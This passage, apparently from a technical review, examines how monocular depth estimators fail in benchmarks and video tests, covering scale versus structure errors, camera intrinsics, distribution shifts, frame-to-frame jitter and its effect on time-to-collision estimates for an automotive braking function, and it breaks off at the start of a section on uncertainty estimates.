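
The study covers 11 recent architectures and 4,406 images. Four architectures require intrinsics, and the other seven ran once with them and once without, which makes 18 evaluations. An image counts as a failure if its δ1 is below 0.5, meaning that the predicted depth is wrong by more than a factor of 1.25 at more than half of the measured pixels. The overall failure rates give each of the seven datasets equal weight.

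MoGe-3 with intrinsics had the lowest failure rate, 7.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent interval of 4.4 to 11.3 per cent for this rate, mainly by resampling the recorded scenes at random and recalculating it. MoGe-2's rate of 8.1 per cent is well inside that interval, so the study does not establish which of the two is better. Depth Pro without intrinsics had the highest rate, 44.0 per cent.

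An average score can hide such failures. Ten images that each have a δ1 of 0.93 have the same average as nine with a δ1 of 1 and one with 0.3, but only the second set includes a failure. MoGe-3's average δ1 was nearly the same on KITTI (0.926) and ETH3D (0.927), a set of high-resolution photographs from 13 scenes, but it failed on 0.3 per cent of the KITTI images (about 2) and 5.5 per cent of the ETH3D images (about 25). The specification entry for the braking function limits how often the estimator may exceed its error limit, and an average score doesn't show how often that happens.

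The next table pools all 18 evaluations. The last column counts the images on which at least 6 of the 11 architectures failed when given the intrinsics.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Failure rate, 18 evaluations pooled | Failures in scale only | Images most architectures failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth v2 | Indoor rooms | 654 | 1.8% | 88% | 2 |
| iBims-1 | Indoor rooms | 100 | 6.3% | 91% | 1 |
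| KITTI | Driving | 652 | 8.6% | 95% | 0 |
| DDAD | Driving | 1,000 | 12.9% | 52% | 3 |
| ETH3D | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 454 | 16.7% | 87% | 6 |
| DIODE | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 771 | 34.9% | 77% | 157 |
| HAMMER | Tabletops filmed by a robot arm | 775 | 37.5% | 87% | 218 |

Even in the best evaluation on each dataset, MoGe-3 failed on 23.9 per cent of HAMMER and 15.2 per cent of DIODE, but on no more than 0.2 per cent of any other dataset. The overall failure rate of 7.7 per cent therefore depends heavily on 7 tabletop scenes in HAMMER and 6 scenes in DIODE. It is not an estimate of how often MoGe-3 would fail on a road, and it is far too low for a robot that works at a table.

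### Wrong scale and wrong structure

Of the failures pooled over all evaluations, 78.8 per cent had intact structure and only the scale was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call the structure intact if δ1 is at least 0.9 after alignment. When they multiplied each failed prediction by its own $s^*$, 98.3 per cent of the failures no longer met the failure criterion. This correction uses the measured depth at every valid pixel, so any correction available in a vehicle would probably achieve less.

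The 98.3 per cent also owes something to the criterion. A scale error just beyond the 1.25 factor makes a whole image fail, whereas a structure error has to affect more than half of the pixels. A second calculation avoids thresholds. With $e_i = \ln(\hat d_i / d_i)$ for the log error at pixel $i$ and $\mu$ for its mean over the image,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \mu^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - \mu)^2$$

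The first term on the right is the error that a single scale factor can remove, and the second is the error in structure. On the failed images, the scale term made up 93 per cent of the total error.

DDAD, a driving dataset whose lidar reaches 250 metres, is the exception. Only 52 per cent of the failures on DDAD were in scale alone, compared with 95 per cent on KITTI. Across all DDAD images, including those that passed, 35 per cent of the predictions had flawed structure, compared with 3 to 6 per cent on five of the other datasets. Developers who plan to correct an estimator's scale with a known camera height therefore cannot count on the near-complete fix that the pooled figures suggest.

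DDAD is also not a zero-shot test for every model, because five of the architectures were trained on it. That training did not reliably help. Metric3D-v2 and the two MetricAnything models, all trained on DDAD, had flawed structure on 12 to 23 per cent of its images, but DepthVLM, also trained on it, had flawed structure on 78 per cent. The range for models not trained on DDAD was 22 to 59 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they left DDAD out, but they could check for overlap only between whole datasets, not between individual images.

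### One constant rarely corrects the scale

A single constant can correct the bias of the scale factor but not its dispersion from image to image. On HAMMER, without intrinsics, MoGe-2 and UniK3D had almost the same mean squared log scale error, 0.101 and 0.108. UniK3D's bias was +0.22, so it typically placed things about 25 per cent too far away, and one constant would remove almost half of its squared error. MoGe-2's bias was close to zero, but its dispersion was 0.32. It overestimated depth in some images and underestimated it in others, often by a third or more, so no constant could help.

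MoGe-2 was the more typical case. Across all combinations of evaluation and dataset, the bias accounted for a median of only 14 per cent of the squared scale error.

Low dispersion within datasets also does not ensure that a scale constant fitted on one dataset will work on another. Metric3D-v2 had the lowest average dispersion within datasets, and its bias was close to zero on five of the seven. On DIODE, however, its bias was +0.40, the overestimate of nearly 50 per cent described earlier. A constant fitted on one of the five would not have corrected that error. A developer who calibrates an estimator's scale on one set of roads therefore needs to check the constant on others, measuring bias and dispersion separately on each.

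### The effect of supplying intrinsics

All seven architectures that can run without intrinsics failed less often with them:

| Model | Failure rate without | Failure rate with | δ1 after alignment, without | δ1 after alignment, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 | 23.8% | 7.7% | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| MoGe-2 | 20.5% | 8.1% | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| MetricAnything (point map) | 11.2% | 9.0% | 0.973 | 0.971 |
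| FoundationGeo | 15.4% | 9.7% | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| UniK3D | 15.0% | 9.8% | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.6% | 14.4% | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Depth Pro | 44.0% | 31.4% | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The gain came from scale, while structure became slightly worse in the first four models, which solve for a shift after the prediction. When the focal length is fixed at its true value, the shift has to compensate for any mismatch between that value and the predicted shape. The shift also changes the overall size of the depths, so intrinsics can affect a model's scale even if its scale head never receives them.

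Supplying intrinsics can even increase the bias on a single dataset. On HAMMER, the same four models had a bias between −0.05 and +0.10 without intrinsics and about +0.2 with them. A vehicle maker knows its camera's intrinsics and should normally supply them, but it has to test the estimator in that configuration, because performance may be worse than a published score obtained without intrinsics.

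Liu and colleagues attributed FoundationGeo's weaker results on DDAD, ETH3D, HAMMER and DIODE mainly to focal lengths that were rare in training. They rendered extra training images at many focal lengths and report better robustness. Jiang and colleagues tested a narrower version of this explanation, that the models misjudge the focal length. They gave DA3METRIC (the metric version of Depth Anything 3) and UniK3D the true focal length and examined the HAMMER images that were hardest for other architectures. Both models still failed on 91 per cent of these images, compared with 9 and 27 per cent of the rest. A wrong focal length cannot explain those failures. The rarity of some focal lengths in training might still contribute, since a network given the correct value may not have learned to use it well.

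### Images that most models get wrong

At least 6 of the 11 architectures failed on each of 387 images, and 90 per cent of these images came from nine recorded scenes. With each dataset weighted equally, the 387 images make up 7.3 per cent of the data but account for 38 to 46 per cent of the shortfall in δ1 for the six best models. This comparison is partly circular, because the images were selected using the models' failures. Jiang and colleagues therefore selected the hard images for each model using only architectures from other families. These images still accounted for 34 to 40 per cent of the shortfall, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for the same number of random images from the same datasets.

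On HAMMER, 169 of the 218 shared failures show an empty table. In six scenes, the robot arm followed the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without, so Jiang and colleagues could compare 371 pairs of images. The average failure rate was 49 per cent without objects and 30 per cent with them, and adding objects reduced the scale error in 10 of the 11 models. The error fell by almost as much when the researchers calculated the scale from the background alone, so the objects improved the estimated scale of the whole scene.

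Printed patterns were associated with the opposite error. All 11 models underestimated distance in recordings of boards with posters, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The boards without posters were recorded separately, with different camera paths, so the posters may not be the cause. Neither experiment took place on a road, but both suggest road tests, such as one in which the plain rear of a box lorry fills most of the image and another in which the same lorry carries a large advertisement.

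Shared failures make it less safe to trust a distance because two different depth networks agree on it. On the shared-failure images, an average of 92 per cent of the failing architectures erred in the same direction. On HAMMER, almost all of them overestimated distance, an error that delays braking. Scene difficulty does not fully explain the agreement, because the models still tended to fail on the same images within a single scene, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.23 on HAMMER and 0.24 on DIODE. Pairing a network with a radar provides much more protection than pairing two networks that infer scale from the same cues.

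MetricAnything's depth-map model was the exception, succeeding on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that nine or more architectures failed. But it generally underestimated distance on HAMMER, and adding objects made its scale error larger, so its bias probably cancelled the error that the other models made. It ranked first of the 11 by average AbsRel, but when the shared failures were excluded it fell to seventh and MoGe-2 rose from fifth to first. A car maker choosing an estimator by average AbsRel would therefore be relying partly on results from photographs of empty tables.

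### ROVR: day, night and rain from the same kind of camera

The night recordings in the previous section came without daytime images from the same cameras. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with recordings from North America, Europe and Asia. Each car carried an identical sealed unit with a camera, a solid-state lidar, satellite positioning and a motion sensor. The unit recorded five images per second, each synchronised with a lidar scan. The lidar has 126 beams, a range of 200 metres on dark surfaces and a precision of 2 centimetres at 50 metres, but it measures depth for only 2 to 3.4 per cent of the image pixels.

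Guo and colleagues trained three older network designs on 193,648 frames and tested them on 10,002 others. They also tested several ready-made estimators that had not trained on ROVR. The table gives δ1 for distances up to 80 metres, without alignment:

| Model | Trained on ROVR? | Normal conditions | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDepthV2 | no | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| UniK3D | no | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
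| Depth Pro | no | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Depth Anything V2, fine-tuned on KITTI | no | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| VA-DepthNet | yes | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| IEBins | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Changing the dataset affected accuracy far more than lighting did. VA-DepthNet trained on KITTI had a δ1 of 0.98 on KITTI. On ROVR, the same version scored 0.09 in one of the paper's tables and 0.15 in another, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The version trained on ROVR scored 0.89, with a drop of only 0.01 at night. Road type also had more effect than lighting, as this version scored 0.91 on highways and 0.81 in cities.

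These results do not show that night driving is safe. The ROVR training data contained almost 22,000 night frames, so the small loss of accuracy at night was measured on a network already trained on night images from the same camera. UniK3D scored better at night and in rain than in normal conditions, which is hard to attribute to the light, and the routes probably differed.

The absolute figures may be unreliable for two reasons. First, Guo and colleagues do not report whether they gave the ready-made models the intrinsics of the camera, which has a wide horizontal field of view of about 100 degrees. Second, UniDepthV2 had an AbsRel of 1.76 in normal conditions, although 65 per cent of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The other 35 per cent must therefore have had an average error of more than 4.5 times the true distance. Errors that large could come from the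 estimator, or from stray lidar points close to the car where the image shows something far away.

The conditions that matter most to a safety case are the rarest in the test set, which has 1,190 night frames and 599 rain frames. At five frames per second, those amount to about four minutes of night and two minutes of rain. Neighbouring frames are nearly the same image, which weakens Guo and colleagues' inference that the test set is large enough because their scores are stable between 2,000 and 10,000 test frames. Most of the rain was moderate, and the test set has no separate category for low sun or for a wet road after the rain has stopped.

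### Three kinds of shift

Changing the dataset alters many things at once. *A benchmark with decomposed distribution shifts for 360 monocular depth estimation* (Albanis, Zioulis and colleagues, 2021) separates these changes into three kinds. In a covariate shift, the input changes, for example the colours a camera produces. In a prior shift, the distances change, so that near or far surfaces become more common. In a concept shift, the relation between input and distance changes, so that similar-looking images have different depths.

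They rendered panoramic images from three-dimensional scans of buildings so they could change the colours without changing the scene itself. They trained a small network on homes and tested it on other buildings. The table gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth, first for ordinary training and then for training with random changes of brightness, contrast and hue.

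| Test images | What changed | Ordinary training | With random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes from the same dataset | Nothing | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| The same homes in different colours | Input | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Homes with different typical distances | Range of depths | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Supermarkets, garages, building sites | Relation | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| The same, in different colours | Relation and input | 70.2% | 75.6% |

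The concept shift reduced performance the most of the three shifts, and adding a colour shift reduced it further. Random colour changes in training almost eliminated the effect of the colour shift but did little to reduce the effects of the other two.

The network is small and the scenes are indoors, so the ranking may not hold for current models on roads. The separation is clear for colour but less so for the rest, because a supermarket also looks different from a living room. The distinction still helps a developer choose a remedy. Suppose an estimator relies on the road plane and learned from a lorry's camera, 2.5 metres above the road. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tyres 30 pixels below the horizon belong to a vehicle 83 metres away. If the camera is instead 1.5 metres above the road, in a car, the vehicle is only 50 metres away. The estimator would therefore overestimate the distance,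 which would delay braking. This is a concept shift, and adding night images or more varied colours to the training data would not remove it.

ROVR differs from KITTI in all three ways. Guo and colleagues suggest that networks trained on KITTI had learned its road geometry, vehicle motion and camera intrinsics. That would be mainly a concept shift, but their data cannot separate the three kinds of difference.

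### Glass, mirrors and missing measurements

Transparent and reflective surfaces can mislead the estimator and leave gaps in the measured depth used to check it. The estimator may report the depth of what lies behind a window or appears in a mirror. Solid-state lidar gets fewer returns from such surfaces, and wet asphalt can also reflect the beam away. Pixels without a return are not scored, so an estimator can be wrong on a glass door or a wet road without any effect on its δ1. In DIODE, strongly reflective surfaces and everything beyond the scanner's range have no measured depth, and some outdoor images have measurements for only 4 per cent of their pixels.

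Two indoor datasets, Booster and ClearGrasp, do have reference depth for transparent objects or mirrors, and masks showing where they are in the image. *Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both datasets to test CapDepth, an estimator that receives a written description of the scene along with the image. The table gives AbsRel in per cent.

| Model | Booster, transparent or mirror | Booster, all pixels | ClearGrasp, transparent or mirror | ClearGrasp, all pixels |
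|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything | 11.1 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Metric3D-v2 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CapDepth | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Metric3D-v2 had a very low overall error on ClearGrasp, but its error on the transparent objects was more than four times as high. The specification for a robot that handles glassware would need the figure for transparent objects. The gap is much smaller for Depth Anything V2 and CapDepth, so newer models have reduced this problem. The written descriptions account for only part of CapDepth's advantage. Without sentences about where objects are, its error on Booster's transparent and mirror surfaces was 4.3 per cent, still below that of Depth Anything V2.

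All of these scores were calculated after fitting scale and offset, so they do not measure accuracy in metres. The two test sets contain 228 and 286 indoor images, with no glass façades, bus shelters or polished tankers. The same paper reports results for 120 road images taken on rainy nights. Even after alignment, the lowest AbsRel on these images was 23 per cent, for Depth Anything V2, compared with 24.9 per cent for CapDepth.

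### Choosing a failure criterion that fits the hazard

Jiang and colleagues fixed their threshold of 0.5 in advance and did not tune it to the results. That makes it fair for comparing models, but it does not come from an analysis of any vehicle. Three invented predictions for the braking example, with a stopped car 40 metres ahead that covers 3 per cent of the measured pixels, illustrate the difference:

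| Prediction | δ1 | Benchmark result | Effect on braking at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car placed at 55 m, everything else exact | 0.97 | Pass | Too late |
| Every distance 18% too long | 1.00 | Pass | Too late, because the limit is 13% |
| Every distance 23% too short | 0.00 | Fail | Early, but the car stops in time |

The benchmark fails only the prediction that would not cause a collision with the stopped car. A low failure rate by this criterion is therefore not evidence that the estimator meets the specification entry, and the estimator could meet the entry despite a high failure rate.

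Developers can keep the test design but replace the criterion. They would record approaches to stationary cars with the vehicle's own camera and a reference lidar, run the estimator with the camera intrinsics it will use in operation, and count the approaches on which it would trigger braking too late, as in the hazard analysis. Public datasets are useful earlier, for rejecting estimators with a large or unstable scale error and finding scenes that most models get wrong, but few of their recordings are likely to contain a stationary car at the right distance, let alone in low sun on a wet road.

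## Video tests: depth that changes from frame to frame

Tests on separate images measure the error in each distance estimate, but not how that error changes from one frame to the next. Both matter for a braking function, which uses successive distances to calculate how fast an obstacle is approaching. Even if the error is small in every frame, its changes between frames can make the calculated speed useless.

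### Why the distance to a parked car varies

A single-image estimator computes each depth map independently of other frames. Two frames of the same parked car are never identical. The sensor noise differs, the car's edges fall on different pixels, the suspension changes the camera's pitch, and a lorry may leave the view. Any of these differences can change the estimate. The experiments on MonoDepth and HAMMER showed that a small change in pitch can shift a car's estimated distance, and that objects entering a scene can change the estimated scale of the whole scene.

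The resulting errors follow three patterns:

- **Flicker** is random variation at individual pixels, often along the edges of objects.
- **A scale jump** stretches or shrinks the whole depth map between two frames. Yoon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *VDPP*, call such global scale variations a primary source of instability.
- **Drift** is a slow change of scale in one direction over many frames.

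Models that link frames are particularly prone to drift, because each frame can inherit the scale error of the one before. *SCOPE* (2026) explains that errors accumulate when a model constrains only consecutive frames. Models that process a video in overlapping windows also drift, which the paper attributes to short training sequences.

### Closing speed and time to collision

Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and the estimator delivers ten distances per second, each with an independent error of 1 per cent (one standard deviation), or 0.4 metres. The software subtracts two successive distances and divides by 0.1 seconds. The standard error of the closing speed is then

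$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.4}{0.1} \approx 5.7 \text{ m/s}$$

This estimator would have an AbsRel below 0.01 and a δ1 of 1. Yet a car that keeps a constant distance would appear to approach at more than 5.7 m/s in about one in six speed calculations. If the errors stay independent, a faster camera increases the standard error of the speed, to 17 m/s at 30 frames per second. A 10 per cent jump in scale changes the car's estimated distance by 4 metres, which at 10 frames per second looks like a speed of 40 m/s.

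Many braking functions use the time to collision (TTC), which is the distance $Z$ divided by the closing speed $v$. Let $r$ be the ratio of estimated to true distance, and $\dot r$ its rate of change. The estimated distance is $rZ$, and it shrinks at the rate $rv - \dot r Z$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{TTC}_{\text{est}}} = \frac{1}{\text{TTC}} - \frac{\dot r}{r}$$

If $r$ is constant, the last term is zero and the scale error cancels. An estimator that places everything 50 per cent too far away reports 60 metres and 30 m/s instead of 40 metres and 20 m/s, and both pairs give 2 seconds.

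A changing scale does not cancel. If $r$ rises by 2 per cent every 0.1 seconds, $\dot r / r$ is 0.2 per second. At a true TTC of 2 seconds, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the collision appears to be 3.3 seconds away. If $r$ rose by 5 per cent every 0.1 seconds, the car would not appear to approach. If $r$ instead falls by 2 per cent every 0.1 seconds, the TTC appears to be 1.4 seconds, and the function may brake needlessly.

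With the 2 per cent rise, a function that triggers braking at an estimated 2 seconds to collision would act when the true time is 1.4 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car would then be 29 metres from a stationary obstacle, about 10 metres less than it needs to stop.

### What filtering removes and what it costs

Software can reduce random errors in the speed estimate by fitting a straight line through several distances instead of subtracting two. The fitted speed describes the middle of the time window, so it is half a window old. The next table assumes the same 0.4-metre error and ten frames per second. Its last column also assumes that the car ahead is already braking at 7 m/s².

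| Frames in the fit | Window | Standard error of closing speed | Age of the estimate | Closing speed understated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 5.7 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.4 m/s |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.25 s | 1.8 m/s |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.4 m/s | 0.5 s | 3.5 m/s |

Simple averaging of distances causes a similar delay. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the average of the last six distances is 5 metres longer than the current distance, which uses up the braking function's whole margin in the hazard analysis. A filter that tracks speed as well as distance avoids this delay only while the speed stays constant.

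Filtering reduces flicker because independent errors partly cancel, but it only spreads a scale jump over more frames. With six frames in the fit, the 10 per cent jump causes a speed error of up to about 10 m/s instead of 40, but the error lasts for half a second. A steady rise in scale passes through the line fit unchanged because it looks the same as a car moving away.

To correct the scale itself, the software needs outside information. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PTC-Depth*, use wheel sensors, as in the geometry section, to triangulate the distances of points in metres from two successive frames. Dividing these distances by the network's relative depth gives an observed scale $S_{\text{obs}}$. The software then updates the scale carried over from the previous frame:

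$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,(S_{\text{obs}} - S_{\text{old}}), \qquad \kappa = \frac{V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}} + V_{\text{obs}}}$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{obs}}$ are the estimated variances of the two scales. A noisy observation has a large variance, so $\kappa$ is small and the scale changes little. A small $\kappa$ again delays the response to real changes. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.2, the filter needs ten frames to make about 90 per cent of the adjustment.

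On one roadside sequence, the filter halved the disagreement between consecutive depth maps and raised δ1 from 0.66 to 0.74. It uses only past and current frames, so it could run live. But Han and colleagues report that triangulation fails when the camera moves almost straight ahead, as in fast motorway driving. On their roadside recordings, δ1 was 0.86 up to 20 metres and 0.36 from 20 to 80 metres, the range that includes the braking example.

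### Measures of temporal consistency

**Jitter** follows individual points on surfaces through a video. For point $k$ in frame $i$, let $e_k(i)$ be the logarithm of estimated depth divided by true depth. Over $T$ frames,

$$\text{jitter}_k = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \lvert e_k(i+1) - e_k(i) \rvert$$

*Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure multiplied by 100, so a score of 2 means that the ratio $r$ changes by about 2 per cent per frame. Without the absolute value, this change divided by the time between frames would be the $\dot r / r$ in the TTC formula. Jitter is therefore the measure most closely related to braking, but calculating it requires the true depth and motion of every point, which in practice means using computer-generated video.

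**The temporal alignment error (TAE)** needs only the camera's motion. The test software moves each depth map into the viewpoint of the next frame and compares the two maps, then does the same backwards. With $f$ and $g$ for the forward and backward steps,

$$\text{TAE} = \frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left[\text{AbsRel}\big(f(\hat D_k), \hat D_{k+1}\big) + \text{AbsRel}\big(g(\hat D_{k+1}), \hat D_k\big)\right]$$

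where $\hat D_k$ is the depth map of frame $k$. (Han and colleagues print a slightly different divisor, which hardly matters in a long video.) TAE scores are usually also multiplied by 100.

**The temporal gradient square error (TGSE)** of Yoon and colleagues compares the change in estimated depth at each pixel with the change in true depth $D$:

$$\text{TGSE} = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\left[(\hat D_{t+1} - \hat D_t) - (D_{t+1} - D_t)\right]^2$$

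Squaring gives large jumps extra weight. An estimator that places everything 5 metres too far away has a TGSE of zero.

**The spread of the scale factor** is the standard deviation of $s^*$ over the frames of a video. *EndoStreamDepth* (2025) uses a similar measure for endoscopic video.

The following invented example compares two of these measures. A car stays exactly 40 metres ahead for 101 frames, or ten seconds.

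| Error in the estimated distance | Jitter × 100 | Spread of $s^*$ | Error in closing speed between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% too far | 0 | 0 | None |
| Alternately 1% too far and 1% too near | 2.0 | 0.01 | 8 m/s, alternating in sign |
| Grows evenly from 0 to 20% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.8 m/s throughout |
| Jumps from 0 to 20% halfway | 0.18 | 0.08 | 80 m/s, once |

Jitter does not distinguish the drift from the jump, because the spread of $s^*$ over the whole video does not depend on the order of the frames. Testers of a braking function should therefore also plot $r$ against time for each approach and report the largest change within a short window.

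If testers fit a new scale to every frame before scoring, they erase the scale jumps they want to measure. *StereoDiff* (2025) reports results for the model MonST3R on Bonn, a set of indoor recordings with moving people. The AbsRel was 0.034 with a separate fit for every frame, but 0.082 with one fit for each video.

Another weakness of TAE on the road is that it assumes nothing in the scene moves. Suppose the camera vehicle drives 2 metres between frames and the car ahead stays 40 metres away. The calculation puts that car at 38 metres, so a correct estimate of 40 metres counts as an error of about 5 per cent. Hu and colleagues also found that blurring depth maps can improve TAE. When they blurred their own, the score on KITTI improved from 4.04 to 2.56.

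### Steady but wrong

Depth estimates can be steady from frame to frame and still be wrong. On the roadside recordings of Han and colleagues, the video model Video Depth Anything had the lowest TAE of the four methods, 1.98, but its δ1 was only 0.01. They point out that a constant error lowers TAE artificially, and that video models like this one are not designed to recover distances in metres.

The problem also affects models that predict metres. Hu and colleagues measured the jitter of 25 methods on Spring, a dataset rendered from an animated film. VeloDepth had the lowest jitter score, 0.72, but only 22 per cent of its pixels on Spring passed the δ1 test when it received the true camera intrinsics. The jitter score could not show this error because they had first fitted one scale and one offset to each video. A run-time monitor that checks only for inconsistency between frames would also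 miss such an error.

### How video models link frames

Older methods adjust the depth maps of a finished video until they agree with the camera's motion. According to the survey *Video Understanding* (2026), this reduces flicker but adds computation and depends on accurate motion estimates. Most current models instead use several frames at once through attention, which relates each part of one frame to parts of others. Some start from a video generator, which has already learned how scenes change over time. Others carry information forward from earlier frames.

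A model that uses later frames cannot run live, because it has to wait for them. VDPP, by Yoon and colleagues, smooths the output of any single-image estimator and handles more than 43 frames per second on a small embedded computer. But its published formula for one frame includes features from up to 16 later frames. At ten frames per second, waiting for all 16 would take 1.6 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel 32 metres.

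Hu and colleagues at Apple compared Depth Pro 2 with single-image models and the main video models on 50-frame clips from two animated films, Sintel and Spring. The table gives jitter multiplied by 100, and speed for 1920 × 1080 images on a data-centre graphics processor.

| Model | How it links frames | Later frames in this test? | Jitter, Sintel | Jitter, Spring | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
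| Depth Pro | Not at all | no | 11.26 | 8.99 | 23.4 |
| MoGe-3 | Not at all | no | 5.13 | 2.91 | 3.3 |
| FlashDepth | Carries information forward | no | 5.33 | 2.19 | 15.2 |
| VeloDepth | Carries depth forward | no | 3.40 | 0.72 | 16.8 |
| VGGT | Attention over the whole clip | yes | 2.61 | 1.02 | 0.9 |
| Video Depth Anything | Attention in 32-frame windows | yes | 2.55 | 0.88 | 8.6 |
| DVD | Adapted video generator | yes | 2.52 | 1.51 | 3.6 |
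| π³ | Attention over the whole clip | yes | 2.13 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| DepthCrafter | Video generator | yes | 2.09 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| Depth Pro 2, largest version | Attention over the clip | yes | 1.39 | 0.86 | 5.3 |

The best single-image model in the table has more than twice the jitter of most video models, so linking frames clearly helps. The ranking of the video models is less certain. *Towards Consistent Video Geometry Estimation* (2026) describes VGGT and π³ as fluctuating noticeably between frames and DepthCrafter as smoother, but π³ and DepthCrafter have almost the same jitter in the table. The paper bases that description on a visual comparison of examples, which is weaker evidence than the jitter scores.

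Neither film resembles road footage. The only road recordings in Hu and colleagues' consistency tests are from KITTI, where Depth Pro 2 had a TAE of 4.04, worse than VeloDepth (3.30) and Video Depth Anything (3.84). They consider TAE unreliable on KITTI because it favors blur and the lidar measurements are sparse. The objection is fair, but it leaves no good evidence that Depth Pro 2 is the steadiest model on road video.

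### Depth Pro 2 and its long-sequence test

The first third of Depth Pro 2's network processes each frame separately. In the rest, layers that work within a frame alternate with layers that exchange information between frames. Hu and colleagues trained it on single images and on clips of up to 32 frames, with an additional loss for inconsistency. For a pixel in one frame, the training program uses the predicted depth to place the point in space, then projects it into another frame with the known camera positions. If the point should appear there at depth $z'$ and the network predicts $\hat Z$, the penalty is

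$$\left\lvert \frac{1}{z'} - \frac{1}{\hat Z} \right\rvert$$

The program leaves out hidden points and moving objects, for which this comparison would be wrong. The loss therefore trains the network to keep its depth estimates steady for a parked car, but does not apply to a car driving ahead.

The exchange between frames appears to reduce jitter more than the loss does. Switching off the exchange in the largest version raised jitter on computer-generated clips from 0.24 to 0.84, while training a smaller version without the loss raised it only from 0.36 to 0.41.

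Depth Pro 2 has two modes for long videos. The buffered mode collects a clip of frames and processes them together, so earlier frames benefit from later ones. The unbuffered mode processes each frame on arrival and uses only that frame and stored information from earlier ones. Hu and colleagues tested both on 300-frame sequences from DynamicReplica, a computer-generated dataset, and supplied the true focal length:

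| Mode of the largest version | Frames processed together | Jitter × 100 | Could it brake a car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 1 | 0.860 | Yes, but with the most jitter |
| Buffered, recommended setting | 16, with 4 shared between clips | 0.291 | No, the oldest frame waits for 15 others |
| Unbuffered, recommended setting | The current frame and 15 earlier ones | 0.300 | Yes, if the hardware is fast enough |
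| Whole video at once | 300 | 0.279 | No |

At ten frames per second, the wait in buffered mode is 1.5 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 30 metres. The unbuffered mode ignores later frames and performs almost as well, which is the most useful result for a vehicle. Its delay was 44 milliseconds on 1280 × 720 images, but this was measured on a data-centre processor that a car is unlikely to carry. The smallest version is much faster and had a jitter of 0.563.

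The test is less informative about drift than about jitter. A scale that grows by 0.05 per cent per frame adds at most 0.05 to the jitter score, but after 300 frames it makes every distance 16 per cent too long, which is more than the braking function tolerates. The metric δ1 stayed near 99 per cent, which rules out drift above 25 per cent in most frames but does not rule out drift of 16 per cent. The test also covered only ten seconds of video, 300 frames at 30 frames per second, and the network had trained on other sequences from the same dataset.

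Other models do become less accurate in longer tests. *Stabilizing Streaming Video Geometry via Dynamic Feature Normalization* (2026) reports 500-frame tests on 100 indoor scenes, in which FlashDepth, Video Depth Anything and the paper's own method all lost accuracy as the sequences grew longer. *DVD* (2026) describes a 1,100-frame video that moves from a desk indoors to a tunnel outdoors. Both DVD and Video Depth Anything failed to keep the same scale across the two places. A car goes through a similar change when it enters a tunnel or leaves a car park, so road tests should include such transitions.

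### Limits on rate and duration

The specification entry from the hazard analysis limits the size of the depth error. For a function that uses closing speed or TTC, it also has to limit how fast the error changes and how long it lasts. At 20 m/s, the additional entries could read:

| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of the ratio $r$ | At most 4.5% per second, measured over 0.5 s | Overstates a TTC of 2 s by no more than 10% |
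| Duration of an overstatement above 13% | Less than 0.25 s | The car travels the 5 m margin in 0.25 s |
| Duration of an understatement that would trigger braking | At most one frame, if the function waits for two | Prevents needless braking |

The 10 per cent figure is a placeholder, and the vehicle maker would have to set the actual value. The first limit is strict, since independent errors of 1 per cent per frame would break it about 3 per cent of the time with a six-frame line fit at 40 metres. The third limit requires waiting for a second frame, which delays all real braking by 0.1 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 2 metres.

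These limits hold only for the configuration the developers tested. The entry should state the mode, the number of earlier frames used, the filter and its delay, and the behaviour after a restart or a lost frame, when the stored information is missing or out of date. Developers need to record complete approaches, including some in which the car ahead brakes, using a reference sensor that measures both distance and closing speed.

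## Tests of uncertainty estimates and run-time monitors

The tests described so far compare depth estimates with measurements that a vehicle does not have while driving. Without those measurements, a run-time monitor has to assess whether the estimator is still within its limits. Some monitors use the uncertainty that the estimator supplies with each depth. Others examine the image or compare the depth map with distances from another source.

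### How a network estimates its own uncertainty

**Predicted variance.** The network outputs two numbers for each pixel, a depth $\hat d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(d - \hat d)^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

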